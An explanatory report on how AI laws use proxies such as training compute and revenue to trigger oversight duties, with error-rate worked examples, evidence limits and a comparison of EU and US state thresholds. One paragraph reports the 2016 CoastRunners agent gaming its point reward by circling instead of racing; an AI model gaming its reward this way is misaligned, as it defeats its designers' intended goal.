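# Incidental properties as triggers for AI oversight obligations

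## Why laws use a stand-in for danger

An oversight trigger is the legal test that decides whether an AI system, or the company behind it, owes a duty such as testing, reporting or registration. Most AI laws base this test on an incidental property, or proxy, rather than on danger itself. A proxy is an observable feature that stands in for danger without causing the harm. Common proxies are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model), company revenue, product category and sector. California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight laws for the most advanced models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, treats the question of which companies such laws should cover as still open.

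In 2011 Nevada enacted the first US law on driverless cars. It covered any motor vehicle that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a human operator's active intervention. That definition included cars with automatic collision avoidance, which were already common. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a more detailed definition to avoid effectively banning most new models. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, by contrast, was too narrow. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then turned to a missile that followed an orbital path but came down on its target before circling the Earth. An object is not "in orbit" until it has gone round at least once, so the treaty did not ban the missile, even though it could evade American early warning. A better-drafted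 agreement closed the gap in 1979. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes both cases.

The car with collision avoidance was a false alarm, a harmless system that the trigger catches, and the Soviet missile was a miss, a dangerous system that it leaves out. Lawyers call these errors over-inclusion and under-inclusion, and a single test can produce both. A working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that a test of company size might miss DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of very influential models, but cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying AI out.

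### The main types of trigger

Lawmakers can attach a trigger to a model, a use or a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for attaching it to the company. One statute may combine several tests. Under SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains or starts to train a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can serve many products) with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer, with further duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Department of Technology publishes both definitions. The European Union's AI Act appears twice in the table below because it sorts systems into four tiers of risk and adds separate duties for general-purpose models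 above a compute threshold (*Bounding the Black Box*, 2026).

| Trigger | A law that uses it | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act: general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| Company revenue | SB 53: frontier developers above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use |
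| Number of users | EU Digital Services Act: platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Accept closer scrutiny as a "very large" platform |
| Product category and intended purpose | US Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act: products meant for children of 12 and under | Keep lead in accessible parts to 100 parts per million |
| Sector and type of decision | EU AI Act: systems for fields such as employment, law enforcement and the courts | Pass a conformity assessment, provide human oversight and keep technical documentation before sale |

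A legislature could also base its trigger on what a model can do when tested. Such a capability-based trigger tracks danger more closely than anything in the table except the lead limit, which inspectors check in a laboratory. For practical reasons, AI laws have mostly used other triggers.

### Why lawmakers accept a proxy

People disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and legislators have to act before the disagreement ends. Singer and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because early rules may entrench policies that do not work and late rules may leave society exposed. SB 53 is partly an attempt to escape this dilemma by requiring disclosures and incident reports that should give later lawmakers evidence. These reporting duties need a trigger that works before the evidence exists, because a state that had to prove a model dangerous before requiring a report on its dangers would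 rarely receive the report.

Testing is expensive, and the results are uncertain. An examiner can test an X-ray-reading system on X-rays, but a general-purpose model has no such fixed task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) say this is why general-purpose models are hard to evaluate reliably. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that risk estimates and capability tests track danger better than compute does, but reject them as a first filter because that filter must use something easy to measure early in a model's life. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI risk well, cost and compute thresholds "may be the only tenable proxy available".

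Proxies also benefit companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by a time-based threshold of 12 months, but acknowledges that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for the firms they might cover. It says this is partly why thresholds based on compute, revenue and spending are more common in regulation.

Compute is still an inaccurate proxy for danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute only approximates a model's capabilities, which in turn only approximate risk. The paper therefore opposes using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, but supports using it to select models for closer scrutiny. How much error is acceptable in a trigger depends on the duty it imposes. A ban on release would need a much more accurate trigger than a registration rule, because little is lost if the developer of a harmless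 model has to register it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* defends registration rules on this ground.

### California's criteria for a good definition

SB 53 requires a yearly review of its proxies. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department took public comments until June 2026. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, lists five things the department must take into account. It must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also look at similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the state law's purposes. Finally, it must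 consider how early a developer can apply the definition, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

Early determination means that a person should be able to know, before starting to train or deploy a model, whether the definition covers them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains that candidate proxies differ considerably in how early they can be known. A developer may estimate training compute before training begins, for its own budget. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public appear only once people are using it. This timing limits which duties a law can impose. A state can hardly require a developer to handle training data carefully if the developer learns only after release that the law applied to it.

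Compute also looks attractive for its simplicity. Heim and Koessler give the arithmetic for one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so reaching 10^26 in a week would take roughly half a million such chips. Deciding what to include in the total is harder, but everyone is counting the same kind of thing. The working group warned that where experts have not agreed how to measure a quantity, implementation can stall while the parties argue about method.

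The last criterion, external verifiability, favors definitions that someone other than the developer can check. The working group had in mind an earlier AI policy in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope and many concluded that they had no obligations. Compute is harder to verify than its reputation suggests. An outside laboratory can rerun a risk evaluation, but checking a compute figure may require visibility into the developer's computing resources. Heim and Koessler think that compute providers could confirm the usage without revealing trade secrets. However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing regimes rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical means of checking them.

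These three criteria match the working group's headings of determination time, measurability and external verifiability almost one for one, because the bill drew on the group's work. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, credits the group's recommendations for the provisions he added that month.

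All three items on the list concern the convenience of a definition, not how closely it follows danger. The statute comes closest to addressing danger where it sets the goal that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, but "frontier" is also a proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reads the word as shorthand for highly capable models that might have dangerous abilities, and points out that a less capable model might also pose severe risks. In its comments on the working group's draft, LawAI had suggested that a definition should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear and be flexible. Clarity overlaps with California's simplicity, and the yearly review brings some flexibility, but none of the three items covers tracking risk or resisting circumvention.

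### Rules against standards

Legal scholars debated this tradeoff long before AI. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, defines in advance what is allowed, while a standard, such as "drive safely", leaves that decision to whoever judges the conduct later. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treated the precision of a law as a matter of costs. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argued that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for judges reviewing their conduct afterward.

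It follows that a rule is worth the work of drafting when it governs many cases, as speed limits do. Few companies train frontier models, so this part of the argument supports compute thresholds only weakly. Kaplow's second point supports them more. When people can easily find out how a rule applies to something they are planning, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is determined only after they have acted. A developer that must test a model before release has to learn of the duty before release, so a court's later finding that the model was "unreasonably dangerous" comes too late.

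Kaplow also distinguishes whether lawmakers settle a law's content before or after the conduct from how detailed that content is, which debates about proxies tend to confuse. A rule may therefore be detailed, and a standard may be simple. Misses and false alarms under a one-number threshold are evidence against that simple rule, but they do not by themselves show that case-by-case judgment would do better. A more detailed rule might also reduce the errors, though at a higher cost to write and follow.

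Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why some errors come with having a rule. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to ensure that only responsible drivers drive, but age and responsibility do not match exactly. An official could treat the age limit as a rule of thumb and waive it for a careful fifteen-year-old, but then the limit would have no force apart from its justification. For Schauer, a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even where it gives the wrong result for its own purpose. In his example, a traffic officer may measure speeds and write tickets but may not decide which speed is unlawful or which speeders to forgive. He regards adherence to rules as a matter of degree, with most legal systems somewhere between rigid rules and free judgment.

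He adds in a footnote that one of the two kinds of error is easier to correct than the other. A restaurant with a "no dogs" rule can easily admit a well-behaved guide dog. Stretching the rule to exclude bears and pigs looks like a larger assertion of authority, at least to someone who worries more about the wrongful use of power than about the failure to use it. Similarly, a regulator might excuse a harmless AI model above a threshold, but it needs a legal power beyond the threshold itself to demand tests of a dangerous model below it. The EU AI Act contains such a power. The Commission can consider other measures, including test results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the numerical threshold.

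### How a proxy stops serving its purpose

The errors Schauer describes may be worth accepting for a workable rule, but LawAI's article is about the cases where they are not. It borrows the term "misspecification" from AI safety research, where it describes a system that doesn't behave as its designers wanted, often because they gave it an easily measured target. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points instead of its place in the race. The agent drove in tight circles collecting power-ups, hit other boats, sometimes caught fire and did not finish the course.

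In LawAI's account, a legal rule has the same layers: a purpose, a text that uses proxy terms, and the effects of that text once courts and agencies have interpreted and enforced it. Governance misspecification occurs when the effects fail to serve the purpose. The article illustrates this with legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example, "no vehicles in the park". The rule is over-inclusive if its purpose is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, because it also bans vehicles that emit none, and under-inclusive if its purpose is to stop loud music, because it allows speakers that are not attached to a vehicle. Whether a trigger is over- or under-inclusive therefore depends on its purpose.

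The article's cases suggest three ways for a proxy to fail. One is that the proxy is only weakly linked to the harm from the start, as with Nevada's definition of a driverless car and the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress meant the Act to collect royalties on digital copying equipment. It expected digital tape recorders to become a household item and wrote a definition that left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the device fell outside the Act because it copied only from hard drives. The law was obsolete less than six years after its enactment.

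In other cases the stand-in tracked danger well at first but became less reliable. During the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. The threshold was 195 in 1991. Ordinary computers kept overtaking it, and the government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 level. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold of this kind would have worked, yet controls in this form lasted until 2006.

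*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts the same for compute thresholds for AI. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can cross a fixed threshold, and better algorithms make the models below it more capable. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard image set fell from $1,000 to $5. The article concludes that any compute threshold will probably become both over- and under-inclusive soon after it takes effect. Heim and Koessler agree about the direction but think the change may be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust. They add that the right adjustment is not obvious, because more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, while growing evidence that the models above it are harmless would be a reason to raise it.

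The third kind of failure comes from people adapting to the proxy. Unlike decay, which happens with or without a rule, it occurs because the rule gives companies a reason to redesign their products. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there as the A800 and H800. A year later the department barred those as well, without the usual 30-day wait, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip around a threshold, she would "control it the very next day".

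A proxy is easier to evade when someone can change the measured property and keep the dangerous one. The Soviet missile, for example, did not need to complete an orbit to reach its target. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is comparatively hard to evade in this way, because a developer that cuts it will generally end up with a less capable and so less risky model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) casts more doubt on relying on any single measure. Cost and compute usually rise together, but a developer can trade one for the other through its choice of training data. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computation to produce, while data written by people is expensive and takes none. A company facing only a compute threshold could therefore use more human-written data, and one facing only a cost threshold could use more machine-generated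 data.

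## Measuring how often a trigger is wrong

A trigger sorts AI models into those subject to an oversight duty and those that are not. Statisticians call any such procedure a classifier, and they score it the same way whether it sorts models, blood samples or emails. To score a trigger, they need to know whether it caught each model and whether that model was dangerous.

In an invented example, developers have released 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous. A compute threshold catches 12 of the dangerous models and 30 of the 980 harmless ones.

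| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Not caught | 8 | 950 | 958 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The trigger misses 8 of the 20 dangerous models, a miss rate of 40%. It also catches 30 of the 980 harmless models, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Of the 42 models it catches, 12 are dangerous, so its precision is about 29%.

Quoting only one of these numbers can make the same law look good or bad. The false-alarm rate is 3%, but about 71% of the models under oversight are harmless, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1. If only 2 of the 1,000 models were dangerous and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 4%. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, since a law that covered no models would classify 980 of them correctly, more than the 962 the threshold gets right.

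### Combining conditions with "and" or "or"

Legislators often add a second condition. Suppose the law covers a model only if it crosses the compute threshold and its developer has high revenue. Of the models above the threshold, 10 of the 12 dangerous ones and 15 of the 30 harmless ones meet the revenue test. Precision rises to 40% and the false-alarm rate halves to about 1.5%, but the miss rate rises to 50% because the law no longer covers two dangerous models from smaller companies.

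An "and" rule can only shorten the list, so it never catches a dangerous model that the compute threshold missed. It improves precision only if the added test removes a larger share of the harmless models than of the dangerous ones. Precision improves in the example because 83% of the dangerous models pass the revenue test and only 50% of the harmless ones do. If revenue were unrelated to danger, the test would remove the same share of each, so precision would stay at 29% while more dangerous models were missed.

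An "either/or" rule has the opposite effect, catching more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Suppose that, among the models below the compute threshold, companies with high revenue made 4 of the 8 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. A law that covers a model for meeting either test would then catch 16 dangerous models and 125 harmless ones. The miss rate falls to 20%, the false-alarm rate rises to about 13%, and precision falls to about 11%.

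California's SB 53 uses "and" for its heaviest duties, which fall only on developers that pass both the compute and the revenue test. The EU AI Act is closer to "or", because the Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that a provider can avoid the duties by showing that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. If developers showed this for 20 of the 30 harmless models in the example, and no dangerous model was exempted in the same way, precision would rise from 29% to 55% with no additional misses.

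Economists know this choice from Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's work on how organizations approve projects. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes their scheme as a family of rules that accept a proposal when at least *k* of *n* judges vote for it. Requiring every vote corresponds to "and", and requiring only one corresponds to "or". A law could also use a threshold between the two, for instance by covering any developer that meets two of three tests for compute, revenue and number of users.

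### A cost rule for placing the threshold

None of the error rates shows by itself which trigger is best. For that, a legislature has to compare costs. Oversight of a system is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, *H* is the harm that oversight would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of oversight to the developer and the regulator together. American lawyers use the same comparison in the Hand formula, a test for negligence under which a person must take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of an accident times the loss.

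*H* is smaller than the total harm a model could do, because oversight does not always work. Suppose each dangerous model in the example would cause $200 million of damage, and oversight prevents that damage half the time. *H* is then $100 million. The two tests divide the 1,000 models into four groups, and the rule gives the highest cost at which oversight is worthwhile for each group.

| Tests the model meets | Models | Dangerous | Chance of danger | Oversight pays if it costs less than |
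|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and revenue | 25 | 10 | 40% | $40 million |
| Compute only | 17 | 2 | 12% | $12 million |
| Revenue only | 99 | 4 | 4% | $4 million |
| Neither | 859 | 4 | 0.5% | $470,000 |

If the duty costs $20 million per model, the "and" rule is right, because only the top group is worth overseeing. At $8 million, the compute threshold alone does better, and at $1 million, the "either/or" rule does. A registration form that costs $10,000 to complete should go to all 1,000 developers. The right trigger therefore depends on the duty. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to rise as the requirements become stricter.

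Very large harms favor wide coverage, and the state laws on frontier models address mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. If *H* were $10 billion instead of $100 million, every price in the table would be a hundred times higher, and even a $40 million duty would be worth imposing on all 1,000 models. At that level of harm, a $1 million duty breaks even if one model in 10,000 is dangerous, so a regulator could accept 9,999 false alarms for each dangerous model caught.

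This argument is easy to abuse. It depends on an estimate of harm from events that may never have happened, and on oversight that works. If nobody reads the reports that a law requires, *H* is close to zero, and the reporting burden isn't justified however large the possible catastrophe.

Complying with oversight duties also costs more than filling in a form. According to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, studies for the European Commission in 2021 estimated first-year compliance with the AI Act's high-risk rules at EUR 216,000 to 319,000 for one product of a company with 50 employees. If one such product in a hundred were dangerous, the rules would have to prevent about EUR 22 million to 32 million of harm per dangerous product to offset the first-year compliance costs of all hundred.

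False alarms can also make the rest of the system less effective. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary, calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" and says it also makes an exceptional regime less targeted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns of a similar effect in incident reporting, where overly broad criteria can make the important reports hard to find. An agency with a fixed staff has less time for each dangerous model as its list grows, which lowers *H*. However, each false alarm is less of a burden if the duty ends once tests show the model to be harmless.

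A legislature rarely knows exactly how often bad cases occur or how the costs of the two errors compare, and it may not need to. The paper on committees of AI agents combines these quantities into one number, then checks which threshold stays best over a plausible range of that number. In the invented example, a legislature should choose the compute threshold whether its duty will cost $5 million or $10 million.

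Legislators who refuse to put a value on harm could instead cap the miss rate and choose the trigger with the fewest false alarms under that cap. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification. With a cap of 25%, only the "either/or" rule would qualify in the example, and it would produce 125 false alarms. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) reports a test on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, that capped one type of error at 25% across 1,000 random splits of the data. The capped error rates centered below 25%, but the rates for the other type were well above it. The paper proposes letting the classifier decline to decide hard cases and controlling both types of error among the rest. The legal equivalent would be for an agency to review a middle band of models one by one.

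Accurate classification may also matter more than tougher enforcement. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) simulates a regulator that targets actors in a network. Across 720 runs, replacing the worst classifier with a perfect one cut the loss from poor governance by more than half, while the intensity of enforcement made little difference. Under the worst classifier, doubling the intensity raised the loss slightly, from 0.089 to 0.093, but the runs were too noisy to establish that heavier enforcement does harm when classification is poor.

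### Why the real error rates are unknown

Nobody can fill in the first table for real models, mainly because of the column headed "Dangerous". Risk varies by degree, so someone has to decide how much counts as dangerous. *Bounding the Black Box* finds that no major regulatory framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. Experts have not even agreed which models are at the frontier. The 12-month definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* covers whole systems as well as models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts only models, and only those that outperform every model in wide use for at least 12 months.

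The law's own categories cannot serve as the standard for judging a trigger, because they are what is being tested. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that EU lawmakers assessed the Act's risk levels in the abstract, leaving the Commission and companies to work out the risks of actual systems. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticizes the Act's text for implying that only the most advanced models can pose systemic risk. A legislature may have good reasons to limit its duties to those models, but its choice is not evidence that other models are safe. The paper's counterexamples include image models far from the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures. It also points out that a model can lose its systemic-risk label when newer models overtake it, even though its risks and uses have not changed.

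The "Caught" row is also uncertain for compute thresholds, because developers often keep their training compute secret. According to Heim and Koessler, in July 2024 only one model available in the EU had an officially reported figure above the Act's threshold, and outsiders had to estimate the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

Records of harm are an unreliable guide to which models were dangerous, because the triggers affect which harms get reported. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines the existing reporting duties. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The EU's duties attach to high-risk systems and systemic-risk models. As of May 2026, the paper found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident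 reports or encouraged voluntary ones. In the invented example, a regulator that relied on such reports would hear about the 12 dangerous models it already covered but not the other 8, so it would calculate a miss rate of zero.

Even covered companies may fail to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites low compliance with mandatory reporting in other areas, such as adverse reactions to vaccines.

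Successful oversight distorts the record in the opposite direction, making its trigger look less accurate than it is. If oversight prevents the harm from half of the 12 dangerous models it covers, those 6 look like false alarms afterward. An analyst who counts only models that caused harm as dangerous will then find a precision of 14% instead of 29%. The miss rate will also appear to be 57% instead of 40%, because 8 of the 14 harmful models fall outside the law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, has a related problem with the misuse data that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, which also reflect how much each company invests in detection and how much harm it has prevented.

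### What researchers measure instead

The easiest substitute is to count the models or companies that a trigger covers. A count shows how much work a law creates and whether its reach is growing. The Center for Data Innovation argues that California's law will cover far more than its drafters intended, citing a projection that over 200 notable models will be above the law's threshold by 2030. Even if it does, the extra models are false alarms only if they are harmless. In the invented example, a count would give the total of 42 but not its division into 12 and 30. An unusually large number of companies just under a threshold is evidence of avoidance, but it doesn't show how often the trigger is wrong either.

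Incident reviews come closer to measuring harm. The best-known sources, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, collect news reports, so they record the incidents that journalists notice. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data generally reflect reporting behavior more than how often incidents occur. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in a third database, AIAAIC, came from the United States and 5.9% from China. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to US securities regulators, notes that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Those companies are also the most likely to exceed a compute or revenue threshold, so an incident review will tend to make such thresholds look more accurate than they are.

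Raw totals are also unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases of harm, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the twelve concerned individuals. Three were composite entries, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users, and these three presumably account for nearly all of the total. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower bound on harm and separately estimate how many people were exposed, because press attention or wider use can raise a count without any system becoming more dangerous. They give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

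An incident review can still put bounds on the miss rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method from the economist Charles Manski, in which the bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. Suppose there are 20 dangerous models and a reviewer learns of only 10, 6 that the threshold caught and 4 that it missed. The apparent miss rate is 40%. The true rate could be anywhere from 20%, if the threshold caught all 10 unknown models, to 70%, if it missed them all.

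The same paper suggests using the E-value to check comparisons between groups. If covered models appear to cause harm at *RR* times the rate of others, a hidden factor could explain the whole difference only if it raised both the chance of being covered and the chance of harm by a factor of at least *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)). If *RR* is 2, that factor is about 3.4. The paper describes data from the companies themselves as preferable, including logs of failures caught in time, which aviation has collected confidentially for years.

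Expert ratings do not depend on news coverage. The appliedAI Institute for Europe classified 628 German AI startups under the EU AI Act. Five language models voted on each of the startups' products and uses, human reviewers checked the results, and each startup received the label of its riskiest use. The reviewers could not classify 69 startups. They judged 142 of the other 559, or 25.4%, to be high-risk. The Commission had predicted in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Even if none of the 69 unclear startups were high-risk, the share would be 22.6%. However, the institute's figure is a share of companies, while the Commission's is a share of applications. The startups had almost four uses each on average, and one high-risk use was enough to label the whole company high-risk.

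The study also includes a complete table of right and wrong answers, which is rare in this field. The language models missed none of the 142 high-risk startups and wrongly flagged 55 of the 417 others, giving a false-alarm rate of 13% and a precision of 72%. These rates measure how well the models predicted a legal label, with the reviewers' opinion taken as the truth, and the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own. Even a perfect score would show only that software can apply the Act as lawyers do, not whether the startups classified as high-risk under the Act are the dangerous ones.

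Another weakness of ratings is that the law may be unclear to the people applying it. An earlier study of the draft Act, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), could not classify 40% of its sample, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked employees of one large industrial company to classify their own AI systems with an online tool. Of 67 participants, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, most often the one about which other EU product laws applied. In a smaller pilot, only half of those who answered felt confident classifying a system by themselves. Some misclassified a system because they considered how people might misuse it instead of what it was for. The study gives no error rate because it measured difficulty and confidence, but it suggests that people can misapply a trigger by misreading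 it, even when its text covers the right systems.

Compliance audits examine what happens after a law takes effect. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, let companies judge whether it applied to them. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months. That number is hard to interpret because an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition.

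In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years. Both reviews covered employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them, so neither could show how many biased hiring tools the law had missed.

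## How training compute is counted against a legal threshold

Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that it learns from. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The word "active" matters because many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the rest cost almost nothing for that token.

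A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. That is 20% above the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of California's threshold of 10^26.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula for large language models of the standard design. They also accept a count based on hardware, in which the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the average share of that speed they achieve. The guidelines put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about 28 days to train the example model.

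Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, a smaller model can have a higher total. One language model in the guidelines' annex has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another has 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23.

In the EU, developers must estimate total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross 10^25 floating-point operations. If the estimate is lower, they must keep monitoring their compute use.

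Such forecasts are imprecise, so the Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An error within that margin can put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it. For the example model, a best estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 would be within the margin but below the EU threshold, although the true figure is above it.

### Adding fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

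Shorter stages follow pre-training, the first long training run. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on selected examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Writing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes the usual six, so reinforcement learning takes about eight operations per parameter for each token. The table adds invented but plausible amounts of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the example model.

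| Stage | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | Operations added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 trillion | 6 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 billion | 6 | 6 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 trillion | 8 | 8 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |

Fine-tuning on this scale raises the total by only 0.05%, while reinforcement learning raises it by two-thirds. The model would still need about 110 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to reach California's threshold. However, if the developer trains on only one answer in ten, each training token takes 26 operations per parameter instead of 8, because the model has to generate ten tokens for each one used. Reinforcement learning would then add 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than twice as many as pre-training.

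All the laws with a detailed definition include these later stages. In the EU, the count can also keep growing after release, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update could therefore take a model over the threshold months after its launch.

### The laws compared

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report on models above that figure. No model on the market had crossed it then, according to the Center for Data Innovation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures later adopted the number.

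| Law | Training compute | What the text includes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | Compute used to train the model | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 | All compute meant to improve the model before release, including synthetic data | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23, if the model generates language, images or video | Compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Not binding; in use since 2025 |
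| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Signed July 6, 2026; most provisions take effect January 1, 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | House discussion draft as of August 2026 |
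| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, set by decree | Cumulative compute used for training | In effect since January 22, 2026 |

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definition of a frontier model (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) almost word for word, and they also copied its $500 million revenue test. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028.

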